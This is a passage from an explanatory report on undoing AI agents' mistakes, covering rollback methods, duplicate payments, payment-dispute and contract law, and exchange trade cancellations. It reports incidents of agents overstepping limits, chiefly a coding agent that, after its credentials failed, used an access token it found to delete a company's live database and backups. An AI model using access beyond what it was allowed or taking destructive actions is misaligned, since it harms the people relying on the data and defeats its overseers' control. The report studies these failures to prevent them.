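Risk-based premiums don't have this limit. A fair premium is $5 million without the measure and $1 million with it, so even the smaller company saves $4 million in premiums by spending $1 million on the measure. This only works if the insurer can see what the company does. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't.

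Some precautions that make harm easier to undo are simple to observe. An insurer can check that an agent's log is complete, that the system suspends itself when an audit finds too many errors, and that staff can redo a sample of old decisions from the records. It is much harder to check whether managers will act on a warning from a junior lawyer.

Insurers can also make such precautions a condition of cover. But if a deployer breaks the condition, the insurer may refuse to pay, leaving the victim with nothing. A law that makes insurance compulsory should therefore require the insurer to pay the victim first and then recover the money from the deployer. The insurer would bear the loss if the deployer was insolvent, so it would have a strong reason to inspect the deployer's precautions before an accident.

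## Rolling back an AI agent's actions

A deployer needs less insurance if it can undo its agent's mistakes before they cost anyone money. *Rollback* means returning a system to an earlier state, either by running actions that reverse what the agent did or by restoring a saved copy. Rollback is easy when the agent has only drafted a document on its own machine, but harder once other people are working in the same files. Some actions take effect in outside systems where the deployer cannot reverse them.

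### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide an agent's actions into four classes according to what undoing them would take.

| Class | What undoing it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Nothing, because the action changed nothing | Querying a database |
| Reversible | An action that is its exact inverse | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
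| Compensable | A further action that brings the result within acceptable bounds | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee |
| Irreversible | Nothing works, or the cost is prohibitive | Deleting the only copy of some data |

The paper calls the read-only class "idempotent", although programmers usually use that word for any action that has the same effect whether it runs once or repeatedly.

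A more capable model can't change an action's class after the fact. Software can always restore an agent's working memory to an earlier point, but a delivered email stays in the recipient's inbox. If a compensable action turns out to be wrong, someone has to spend time or money compensating for it, and an irreversible one stays wrong. Deployers' effort is therefore well spent on changes such as adding a cancellation function to a booking tool or moving the irreversible step to the end of the task, which make mistakes easier to correct in a way that a better prompt cannot.

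The same action can belong to different classes in different circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

1. Someone has recorded the whole prior state, in a version history or a copy made before the action.
2. Whoever acted already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

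When the property company's agent reported a stranger's default to a credit bureau, the company could have failed two of these conditions even with a perfect log. This is because only the bureau can correct its file, and a lender may already have read it.

Even closing a browser tab is hard to classify as reversible or irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web forms, closed the tab without saving and then reopened it. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. The browser versions and test methods differed, so the results don't rank the browsers fairly, but they show that a tool's name is a poor guide to whether its effects can be undone.

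### Compensating in reverse order

In 1987, the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a way to undo long tasks, which they called a *saga*. The designer splits the task into steps and pairs each step with a compensating one. If something goes wrong, the software runs the compensating steps for the completed steps, starting with the most recent.

Suppose an agent books a trip:

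| Step | Action | Compensating step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a flight for $400 | Cancel it for a $50 fee |
| 2 | Book a hotel for $600 | Cancel it free of charge |
| 3 | Charge the customer $1,000 | Refund $1,000 |

If the customer's card fails at step 3, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight. If the customer pays and then notices that the dates are wrong, the software refunds the money before cancelling the hotel and then the flight. The reverse order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If the hotel gave a discount to people with a flight booking, cancelling the flight first could make the hotel raise its price or reject the next request.

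The saga doesn't restore the original state exactly. The $50 is gone, and if the agent was holding the last seat, another traveller may have bought a more expensive ticket elsewhere. An ordinary database transaction avoids this by hiding its changes until they are all complete, but an airline and a hotel don't share a database.

The order of the original steps also affects the cost. If the hotel is full one time in ten, booking the flight first wastes $50 each of those times, or $5 per trip on average. Booking the hotel first wastes nothing, since the agent can cancel it for free if there are no flights. An agent should generally leave the steps that are hardest to undo until the others have succeeded.

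Compensating steps can also fail, for example because the airline's website is down. The software therefore has to record which steps it has completed and retry the rest. If a step keeps failing, the software has to pass it to a person.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that logs each tool call and looks up its compensating action when an error occurs. If it can't find one, it assumes the tool had no side effects. This default is dangerous because a developer may have forgotten to list a refund for the payment tool, and the software would then assume that a payment, like a web search, doesn't need to be undone. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier instead treats unknown tools as irreversible, which will sometimes be too cautious but won't leave a payment in place by accident.

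### Preparing the reversal first

Some actions destroy the information needed to reverse them. After an agent has deleted a database, no amount of reasoning will tell it what the rows contained. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, deal with this by building each tool in three phases:

1. *Prepare* saves whatever a reversal would need, such as a copy of the database's structure and rows.
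2. *Execute* carries out the action and deletes the database.
3. *Reverse* is a finished script that restores the database from the copy. The software keeps it ready and runs it only if necessary.

CoAgent is designed for several agents working on the same system at once, where the software sometimes has to undo changes made in the wrong order. In one test, agents diagnosed and repaired faults in a cluster of servers, and a separate agent wrote new tools for them as needed. It wrote 12 tools that make changes to the system, and all 12 had a working reversal. That is encouraging for server administration, where the previous setting is usually available to copy. CoAgent holds back external emails and payments, which it doesn't try to reverse, until every agent ahead of the one taking the action in a fixed order has finished.

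The saved copy lasts only until the software makes the agent's session final, so CoAgent can't reverse a mistake that somebody notices the next day. Making a copy beforehand can also be slow. A one-terabyte database takes about 83 minutes to copy at 200 megabytes a second, and the copy may miss orders that customers place in the meantime. It's often easier to make deletion reversible by hiding the database from users and erasing it a week later.

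If an action can be reliably reversed, a person can let the agent take it and check the result afterwards. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced this idea for agents in *GoEX*, calling it "post-facto validation". They argue that results are often easier to judge than plans, just as it's easier to taste a cake than to assess its recipe, though they accept that a person may need to check how an audit report was produced. For actions that can't be reversed, they propose limiting the possible damage, for example by letting the agent read email but not send it.

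GoEX can undo a change in two ways. It can ask the language model to write a reversing command alongside the original, or it can use versioning, which means keeping a saved version of the files or leaving a database change provisional until the user accepts it. Versioning is more reliable, but a provisional change can keep other users waiting.

When GoEX relies on a reversing command for a database, it first tries the original command and the reversal on a small mock version. The language model writes the action, the reversal and the test, so one misunderstanding can affect all three. Suppose an agent raises every price by 10% and plans to reverse this by cutting every price by 10%. A $100 item goes up to $110 and then down to $99. A test that compares prices would catch the error, but one that only counts rows would miss it.

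### Snapshots and working copies

A *snapshot* saves a whole environment at one moment, so nobody has to write a reversal for each action. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's memory and its environment together. If only the memory were restored, the agent could try to create a file that already exists. The system also keeps information from the failed attempt so that the agent doesn't repeat its mistake.

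Snapshots cover only what the deployer controls. The Planarian system therefore takes snapshots of local data and records a compensating action for each remote change. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several such recovery systems and finds that, with all of them, effects that have already reached outside services still have to be handled separately. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

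Another option is to give the agent a working copy, have a person review its changes and apply only the approved ones. Mistakes that the reviewer catches never reach the real system. This suits code and documents, but Lyu and colleagues point out that many live systems can't be usefully copied. A copy of an online shop has no customers, so it won't show how customers would react to a change. Patil and colleagues suggest that services should offer dry runs, which report what an action would do without carrying it out.

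### The PocketOS deletion

A backup is a snapshot too, and it is useless if the agent can delete it along with the original. PocketOS makes reservation software for car-rental companies. According to AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the backups attached to it on 24 April 2026.

A Cursor AI agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login details failed. It found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the deletion took about nine seconds and that the affected company, PocketOS, appeared to have lost three months of reservations. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion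 would affect only the test environment. That explanation is weak evidence of what happened inside the model, but it fits the sequence of events.

Several safeguards existed but didn't apply. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the older programming interface the agent used carried them out immediately. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project, but the one the agent used gave access to the whole account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway admits that the company's setup process hadn't made the difference obvious.

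PocketOS got its data back. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote a long public account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, while the data still seemed lost, but by Sunday 26 April he was reporting that Railway had recovered it. Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as apparently complete, although Railway's first replies had suggested it was impossible. Railway keeps its own copies at another site in case of disasters such as fire or hardware failure, and the agent's deletion had not destroyed every copy.

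Crane and Railway's chief executive agree that the restoration took about 30 minutes once the two were in contact. The deletion had happened on Friday, so PocketOS spent most of the time between the deletion and the restoration looking for help. Under Waghmare and Sufi's conditions, PocketOS had never been able to restore its database itself, because only Railway had the authority to write back the prior state, which still existed.

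That protection was narrow, as another Railway customer soon found after a command run inside a database deleted its tables. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer, who runs a children's science education business and posts as docrocket-mad, asked for the same help that PocketOS had received. The accepted answer on Railway's forum was that the company's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume but not commands run inside a working database, so the customer had to attempt a recovery from the database's own logs. Sometimes there may be no copy at all. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that reportedly erased months of work on a finished season.

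Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, including deletions of backups. This would have saved PocketOS's data, because its customers noticed the loss immediately. It wouldn't save an archive that an agent deletes at 5 p.m. on a Friday if nobody looks for it until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours later. The delay should be longer than the data could plausibly go unchecked. At least one backup should also be out of reach of every credential the agent could find, including those it isn't supposed to use. The deployer can test this by creating a dummy project, trying to destroy it and its backups with those credentials, and timing its staff as they restore it.

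### How far back to go

Restoring a backup undoes everything since it was made, but often only part of an agent's work is wrong. Zhai and colleagues consider what happens when a user changes the instructions halfway through a task. In one of their examples, an agent has researched venues, drafted a budget and sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asks for an outdoor barbecue instead. Their method, *earliest-conflict rollback*, works like this:

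1. Starting from the beginning, the software looks at each compensable or irreversible action and asks a language model whether it still fits the new instructions.
2. It stops at the first one that doesn't, here the proposal, and keeps everything before it.
3. It reverses or compensates for that action and everything after it. Irreversible actions need a special fallback.
4. It cuts the agent's memory back to the point before the conflict, and the agent plans the rest of the task again.

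Zhai and colleagues prove that this rollback point minimises the combined cost of compensation and discarded work. They assume that whether the earlier work can stay depends only on its compensable and irreversible actions, and that going further back never reduces either the cost of compensation or the amount of discarded work. The result follows because rolling back less far would leave the conflict in place, and rolling back further could not lower the combined cost.

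These assumptions can fail. The budget draft is reversible, so the method doesn't check it, even if the new instructions cut the budget in half. A travel company might cancel a whole trip for less than it charges to cancel one part. The theorem also covers only rollbacks that discard everything after a certain point. If action 9 of 20 is wrong and the other 19 are fine, compensating for action 9 alone would probably take less work. The published algorithm reverses actions from earliest to latest, which can fail when later actions depend on earlier ones, so a saga's latest-to-earliest order would be safer.

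The main experiment had 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, divided equally among seven approaches. The agents planned events, arranged travel or published reports using simulated tools, and another copy of the model graded the results from 1 to 5. Five of the approaches show the pattern:

| Approach | Average grade | Steps discarded | Text processed (thousands of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knows the final instructions from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77 |
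| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 117 |
| Earliest-conflict rollback | 3.07 | 0.78 | 137 |
| Continue with the new instructions but undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 137 |
| Ignore the new instructions | 1.99 | 0 | 110 |

A full restart discarded 14.6 times as many steps as earliest-conflict rollback, and the difference in grades was small enough to be chance. Rollback also needed fewer reversals and compensations (0.78 per run, against 3.44), which matters more in practice, since each one could mean a cancelled booking or an embarrassing correction. But it didn't save computing, because the agents took almost as many steps in total as with a restart and processed about 17% more text.

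The design of the experiment also favoured the method. Each change of instructions came right after the first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted it, so there was rarely more than one step to discard. In a separate simulation without a real language model, rollback discarded 2.10 steps and a restart discarded 7.67 when the change came after all such actions. Rollback saves work only if the agent can make a sensible new plan from what is left. With a weaker agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, rollback had an average grade of 2.07, no better than ignoring the new instructions (2.08) and below a full restart (2.48).

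### Other people's later work

All these methods treat the agent as the only one making changes. In a shared system, somebody else may have done good work since the agent's mistake, and restoring the old state erases that work too.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files. An agent edited a file, and in some tests another person then edited a different paragraph. In those tests, restoring the saved file erased that person's edit every time. A more cautious method, which restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, left both edits in place for a person to sort out. A *three-way merge* removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's. Each test used four versions of the file, but these differed only in technical details such as character sets, so they are closer to one test than four.

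Suppose the property company's agent makes mistakes in a tenancy file, and an employee then edits the same file before anyone notices. A three-way merge can undo the agent's changes and keep the employee's. It compares the file as the agent left it with the copy saved before the agent's edit and with the current file. If a line differs from the agent's version in only one of those two files, the merge uses the line from that file. If it differs in both, the merge stops and a person decides.

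| Line | Before the agent | After the agent | Now | After the merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent | $1,200 | $1,350 | $1,350 | $1,200 |
| Telephone | 555-0101 | 555-0101 | 555-0199 | 555-0199 |
| Arrears | $0 | $400 | $250 | Conflict |
| Yearly rent | $14,400 | $14,400 | $16,200 | $16,200 |

The merge corrects the monthly rent and keeps the tenant's new telephone number. It stops at the arrears because both the agent and the employee changed them. The agent had invented a $400 debt, and the tenant had paid $150 towards it. The company now owes the tenant $150, so neither $0 nor $250 is right. Only somebody who knows about the payment can work out the correct balance.

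The yearly rent is more worrying. The employee calculated it from the agent's wrong monthly figure, but the merge keeps it because it is an ordinary edit to a different line. Lyu and colleagues make the same criticism of merging code line by line, which can report no conflict and still produce a program that doesn't run. After a merge, somebody should therefore check any later work that relied on the agent's mistake.

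Waghmare and Sufi found similar problems with Git, the system most programmers use to keep versions of their code. A saved set of changes in Git is called a commit, and a common way to undo the latest commit is to step back to the one before it. This worked when the agent's commit was the latest. When a colleague had added another after it, the command removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's mistake in place, though the colleague's file survived on disk. Git can also reverse a specific commit while keeping later ones, which is better in a shared project. In another test, the agent's commit completed a merge that was already in progress. Undoing that commit restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way.

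The database tests used SQLite, a small database program. When the agent had created a table by mistake, deleting the table usually restored the earlier state. But if somebody had since added a row to it, that row disappeared as well. The database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that compared only the "before" and "after" states would count this as a perfect recovery.

Changing a single value back was safer, because the reversal could include a condition. In the tenancy example, the command would be "set the rent to $1,200 if it is still $1,350". In the SQLite tests, conditional reversals restored the right value when other rows had changed, and did nothing when somebody had changed the same row. A deployer that records the old and new value of each field can use this method for many of an agent's edits, though it won't show whether anyone has relied on the wrong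 value.

In all these experiments, people made their changes one after another. Waghmare and Sufi didn't test what happens if someone saves a file between the check and the restoration. Even a careful method could then overwrite the new work.

The risk that a rollback will erase later work grows quickly with delay. If colleagues edit a file at random times, averaging two edits per eight-hour day, there is a 22% chance that somebody changes it within an hour of the agent's mistake and an 86% chance within a full working day. Checking the agent's work promptly therefore makes rollback safer and limits the original harm.

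### When a restored agent pays twice

Restoring an agent's memory to an earlier state doesn't change its bank's records. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 and then crashes during the next step. The software restores the agent to a point before the transfer. The agent doesn't remember paying, so it pays again, for a total of $1,000.

Payment services' standard defence against duplicate payments is an *idempotency key*, a unique reference that the sender attaches to each payment. If the same reference arrives twice, the service returns the first receipt without paying again. This works for ordinary programs because they resend exactly the same request, but an agent restored to an earlier state writes a new request and may invent a new reference, in which case the service would pay again. Setting the model to be as predictable as possible doesn't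 fully solve this, because tiny rounding differences in the computation can still change its output.

Zheng and colleagues tested restoration with a simulated bank, and the agent paid twice in all 10 restored runs but in none of the 10 runs without a restoration. The experiment was small, but they also found reports of repeated actions or related problems in 12 widely used agent frameworks, including emails sent again and customers charged more than once.

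A duplicate payment can also happen without a restoration, if the first payment goes through but its confirmation gets lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this in 12 business tasks, such as renewing a subscription. Two small language models completed 84% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation was lost and the agent tried again, 53% of the trials produced a duplicate. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash produced duplicates in 66%.

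Keys solved most of this problem, but only when the services receiving them checked them. On tasks that Gemini and another commercial model could normally complete, simple retries led to a correct result 21% of the time. Attaching keys raised this to only 33%, because just three of the 12 tasks used a service that checked them. When the researchers made every service check the keys, the figure rose to 97%, with no duplicates.

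UndoBench calculates each key from the task and the exact contents of the request, so a restored agent that rewords the payment note would produce a different key. Two separate $50 payments to the same supplier within one task could also share a key and be treated as one. It is safer for software outside the agent to give each approved invoice a single key and store it where a rollback can't erase it. If the restored agent asks to pay invoice 1047 again, the software sends the original key and the bank returns the original receipt. Crab, a system described in *Resume Means Resume* (2026), applies a similar idea more generally by giving a restored agent saved replies for the actions it has already completed.

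These methods help little when an operation fails halfway through. Sah and colleagues interrupted four tasks partway through their changes, and neither retries nor keys produced a correct result in any of them. Checking the system's state before retrying worked for one task, in which the agent could see that a new service was already running and only had to direct traffic to it. In another, a lock file left behind by the interrupted operation blocked Git from continuing. A programmer could have deleted the file in seconds, but the recovery software had no step for removing it.

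## Payments, messages and contracts that reach outsiders

A deployer can restore its own files without asking anyone, but it can't take money back out of a supplier's account or unsend an email that a stranger has read. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, a company that sells rollback software for AI agents, warns that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's "four walls of control" are harder to undo. A compensating step, such as a refund, depends on someone else's cooperation. Banks, shops and stock exchanges had this problem long before AI agents existed, and they dealt with much of it by agreeing in advance when an action could be undone.

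Suppose an agent pays $2,000 to the wrong supplier. If the bank *delays* the payment until the next morning, the company can stop it before it arrives. If the payment has already arrived, a rule the supplier accepted beforehand may allow *cancellation*, which requires the supplier to return the money. With *loss-shifting*, the supplier keeps the money and someone else, such as the company's bank or an insurer, bears the cost.

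Delay makes everyone wait, but nobody loses money. Cancellation can hurt a supplier that has already shipped goods. Loss-shifting doesn't reduce the loss, but it can move it to someone who can afford it or prevent the next one.

### Disputed payments

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers to and from consumers' bank accounts. The timetable comes from the CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors* (the CFPB is the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau). Suppose a bank takes $900 from an account for a $90 bill, and the customer reports the error on Monday 1 June 2026:

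1. The report counts if it reaches the bank within 60 days of the first statement that shows the error.
2. The bank has 10 business days, until 15 June, to investigate. If it finds an error, it must correct it within one business day.
3. If the bank needs longer, it must give the customer a *provisional credit* of $810 by 15 June, which the customer can spend freely. It then has until 16 July, 45 days after the report, to finish. For debit card purchases, foreign transfers and new accounts, it has 90 days.
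4. If the bank decides there was no error, it can take the credit back, but it must explain why in writing and provide its evidence on request. For five business days after warning the customer, it must honour cheques and regular payments that the credit would have covered, without charging overdraft fees.

In Michigan, the state kept people's tax refunds while they tried to dispute a fraud charge. With provisional credit, the bank instead goes without the money during the investigation, so the customer can still pay the rent and the bank has a reason to finish quickly. But Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* reports that examiners have found banks that took more than 10 business days to investigate and gave the credit late or not at all.

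Under a separate federal rule for credit cards, a customer who says that goods did not arrive as agreed can complain to the card issuer without contacting the merchant first, according to the CFPB. Card networks also have their own process, the *chargeback*, which merchants agree to by contract when they start accepting cards. The customer's bank takes the payment back from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant. The merchant can reply with evidence, such as a delivery receipt. If the two banks still disagree, the network decides. A merchant that has already shipped the goods may lose both the goods and the money, and some customers exploit this by disputing purchases they really made.

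Other payments are final as soon as they settle. Coinbase's x402 protocol lets an agent pay a website in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, a law firm's analysis, points out that x402 gives nobody a right to reverse a payment. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but usually only when a court or the police ask. An ordinary buyer depends on the recipient to send the money back.

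Irreversible payments make sense for tiny amounts, because a dispute about a one-cent article would cost far more than a cent. But an agent stuck in a loop could make 50,000 such payments overnight and lose $500. A spending cap, enforced by software the agent can't change, could limit the loss to $20 a day. For a large purchase, the buyer can use an escrow service, which holds the money until the goods arrive.

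### When an agent buys the wrong thing

Payment rules mostly depend on whether the customer authorised the payment, which is an awkward test to apply when an AI agent makes the purchase. FBT Gibbons gives the example of a consumer who asks an agent for a replacement filter and gets the wrong one at double the price. Because the consumer gave the agent access to the account, the purchase may not count as unauthorised under Regulation E. No regulator has settled this question. British law has a similar gap. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), a buyer who approves a payment with a PIN or fingerprint is ordinarily bound by it, even if an AI system chose the goods. The Treasury's consultation on agentic payments closed in October 2026, and Chargeflow (2026), a company that sells dispute software, found no published response by mid-November.

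Several companies have published protocols that record what a user allowed an agent to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses signed digital records called mandates. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase with the user present works roughly like this:

1. The merchant signs the final basket, with its prices.
2. The user sees the basket on a screen that no AI model controls, and signs it.
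3. The merchant and the payment companies check the signature and return signed receipts.

A user who will be away signs a set of limits in advance, such as a list of merchants and a maximum price. The agent later signs the purchase, and the merchant and payment companies check it against the limits. The agent may present the limits again only if the previous attempt was rejected, which should stop it from buying the same thing twice by mistake.

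These records make it easier to establish what happened, but AP2 leaves the resolution of disputes to others. An earlier version of AP2 distinguishes wrong purchases that the user approved from those that broke the user's instructions, and offers this only as a guide because each payment network sets its own liability rules. The likely results are:

| What went wrong | What the signed records show | Who probably bears the loss |
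|---|---|---|
| The user approved a basket with the wrong item in it | The user's signature on the wrong item | The user, unless the merchant accepts returns |
| The agent broke a signed limit | A purchase that doesn't match the limit | Whoever should have checked the limit, or the agent's provider |
| The agent kept to the limits and still bought the wrong thing | Records that all match | The user, unless somebody has promised to pay |

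The problem in the last row is the hardest to fix. *RAILS* (2026) describes a case in which an agent may spend up to $60 at approved merchants. It buys the wrong variant of a product, and the merchant delivers what the agent ordered. The card network has no grounds for a reversal, because every check passed. More signatures wouldn't help, since the user never wrote down the preference that ruled out that variant.

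Sometimes the agent can't tell what it is agreeing to. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which tests how well merchants' websites work for agents, describes an agent that read everything a page displayed about a stay and still couldn't tell whether the stay fitted the budget. The agent would also have had the only record of the terms the page displayed. A merchant could give both sides better evidence by signing a copy of what it showed.

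Card companies have only begun to deal with purchases made by AI agents. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, reports in its newsletter *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* that Visa's rules require "cardholder-defined payment instructions" and 120 days' retention of order confirmations. It notes that settling a dispute also takes evidence of what the user asked for and how the agent interpreted it, which the dispute system doesn't yet collect. Chargeflow reports that Visa gave agent platforms new duties in October 2026 but added no separate rules for disputes. American Express announced plans in April to protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error, provided the agent is registered and has sent the company the customer's authenticated intent. The plan is sensible if the company carries it out, because a card company can spread the cost over many customers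 and stop registering agents that keep making mistakes.

Few disputes have tested any of these rules. Kubinec (2026), in *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*, describes adoption as limited so far, and Visa says the vast majority of deployments still involve a person. Courts may eventually consider the agent's design as well as the card rules. In a hypothetical case in *Acting with AI* (2026), a user asks an agent to arrange meetings at Davos, and the agent agrees to a five-figure sponsorship to get them. The paper argues that such a general request should not authorise a commitment that large, and that the developer or deployer may be liable if the agent had no spending cap and didn't have to ask the user first.

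Even a full refund can leave the customer worse off. If an agent books a $200 hotel room in the wrong city and a replacement costs $600, refunding the first room leaves the customer $400 short. Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services* (2026) therefore advises companies to decide in advance what counts as a booking error, how soon the customer must report it, and whether reimbursement covers a more expensive replacement.

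### Contracts made by mistake

Getting a payment back doesn't end the contract behind it, and the seller may still demand the price. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Section 14 lets two computer programs form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, from the law firm Proskauer, gives the example of a user who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium dog food" and an agent that orders 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. The firm concludes that the Act tends to make the user responsible for such an order.

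Section 10 lets people escape some mistakes. In the version printed in the Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 10, §9410. Effect of change or error*, as in the model law, a person can avoid the effect of an error if all these conditions hold:

- An individual made the error while dealing with the other side's automated program.
- The program gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it.
- On learning of the error, they promptly told the other side that they hadn't meant to agree.
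- They took reasonable steps to return whatever they received, or to destroy it if the other side asked for that.
- They had not used it or benefited from it.

A seller can't remove this right in its terms and conditions. The right fits somebody who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a website with no confirmation page. It is a poor fit for the dog food order, because section 10 covers an individual's errors and the buyer's agent made this one. The buyer could argue that the error was the ambiguous request, and Proskauer thinks the section may be relevant to misunderstood requests. But most online shops display the order before taking payment, and it is unclear whether showing that page only to the agent gives the buyer an opportunity to correct the error. A company can't use this right because it isn't an individual.

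When section 10 doesn't help, the ordinary law of mistake applies. A party that makes a mistake is usually still bound by the contract unless the other side knew or should have known of the mistake, or enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. A shop might well have reason to question a household's order for 202 boxes of dog food, but a hotel in Queens has no reason to question a booking by someone whose conference is in Manhattan.

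The EU and Britain have a simpler rule that lets consumers cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. Nobody has to establish whether the agent misunderstood, so the rule would cover both the dog food and the wrong variant in *RAILS*. It excludes hotel rooms for specific dates and goods made to order, and it doesn't protect businesses.

Businesses can write a similar right into their contracts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which a company authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realises during the negotiations that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent had checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The paper suggests that the agent should ask for confirmation before committing, or that the marketplace should provide a cooling-off period. The seller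 has to keep the servers available during this period, so it should be short and should probably end once the seller ships them.

### Cancelling trades

Stock exchanges have the most experience with machines mistakenly making contracts at high speed. US exchanges can cancel a "clearly erroneous" trade, meaning one whose price was far from the market price just before it.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent and mostly recovered within minutes. Some shares in large companies sold for a penny, and others for $100,000. The exchanges decided afterwards to cancel trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m., just before the worst of the fall. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $15.60, or 61% below its earlier price, got it back, while someone who had sold it for $16.40, or 59%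 below, lost $23.60.

Any threshold separates some similar cases, but the greater problem in 2010 was that nobody trading that afternoon could have known where the threshold would be. Regulators approved clearer rules that September. For events affecting fewer than five stocks, exchanges would cancel trades at least 10%, 5% or 3% from the reference price, with the smallest percentage for the most expensive shares. For events affecting 20 or more stocks, the threshold was 30%. A firm normally had 30 minutes to request a review.

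On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, had failed to install new software on one of its eight servers, and old code on that server began sending orders without stopping. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, Knight's system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight lost more than $460 million.

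The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, because the prices of most of the others had moved by less than 30%. Knight's chief executive reportedly asked the commission's chair, Mary Schapiro, to allow more cancellations, and she refused. Knight needed a $400 million rescue within days and later merged with a competitor.

Refusing to cancel the trades was right, mainly because other traders had already acted on them. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares from a malfunctioning system at $10 each, when they normally trade at $30, and resells them at $25. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader still has to deliver 1,000 shares. Buying them at $30 costs $30,000, but the trader received only $25,000 for them, so the trader loses $5,000 because of someone else's mistake. Cancelling the resale as well would pass the problem to the next buyer. The deadline for cancelling is so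 short because more people rely on the original trade the longer the exchange waits.

Some of the firms that traded with Knight probably noticed something was wrong and took advantage of it. They have a weaker claim to keep their profits, but nobody could have sorted 4 million trades by motive before the market opened the next day. A fixed threshold is somewhat less fair, but everyone can predict how it will apply.

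A trading platform without a rule for cancelling mispriced trades may be unable to cancel even an absurd one. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, caused it to match orders from a trading firm, B2C2, at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that Quoine had broken its contract, because its own terms made completed trades irreversible. The court also found that B2C2's programmer, when writing the software, had no knowledge of a mistake that would have voided the trades. A marketplace where agents trade with each other should therefore publish its cancellation threshold and deadline before the first sale.

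### Messages and disclosures

Some mail systems let the sender recall an email, but this generally works only when the recipient is in the same organisation. The most useful protection is a holding period before sending, during which the message waits in a queue and anyone in the company can stop it.

A holding period helps only if someone checks the queued messages before they go out. Suppose an agent queues messages evenly around the clock and an employee reviews them daily at 9 a.m. The employee would see about 2% of the messages in time with a 30-minute hold, and all of them with a 24-hour hold. Delaying a demand for unpaid rent by a day does no harm, but delaying a gas leak warning that long would be dangerous, so the length of the hold should depend on the type of message. A hold would have given the property company a chance to notice that its demand was addressed to someone who had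 never been its tenant.

Deleting information doesn't make people who have read it forget it. How much the deployer can still do depends on whether it can make the information useless. If an agent publishes a password, the deployer can change it so that the published one stops working. It should do this before deleting the post, because automated programs search public websites for passwords and may already have a copy. It should also check whether anyone used the password in the meantime. Nobody can change a medical diagnosis that has been published. A trade secret generally loses its legal protection once it becomes public, and although a court can order a competitor not to use it, the competitor's engineers will still know it.

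False accusations are also hard to withdraw. In a 1994 experiment by the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read reports about a warehouse fire. One report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one corrected this, saying the cupboard had been empty. Many readers still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, even though they remembered the correction. They did so less often when the correction came with another explanation, such as evidence of arson.

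The result comes from a story about a fire, which differs greatly from a credit decision, but it suggests how to write a retraction. "Please disregard our previous message" leaves the reader wondering what the accused person did. The property company should tell everyone who received the false report that its software confused two people with the same name, and that the accused person never rented from the company or owed it anything. It can do this without identifying the tenant who does owe the rent.

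## Limits on deployment based on what can be undone

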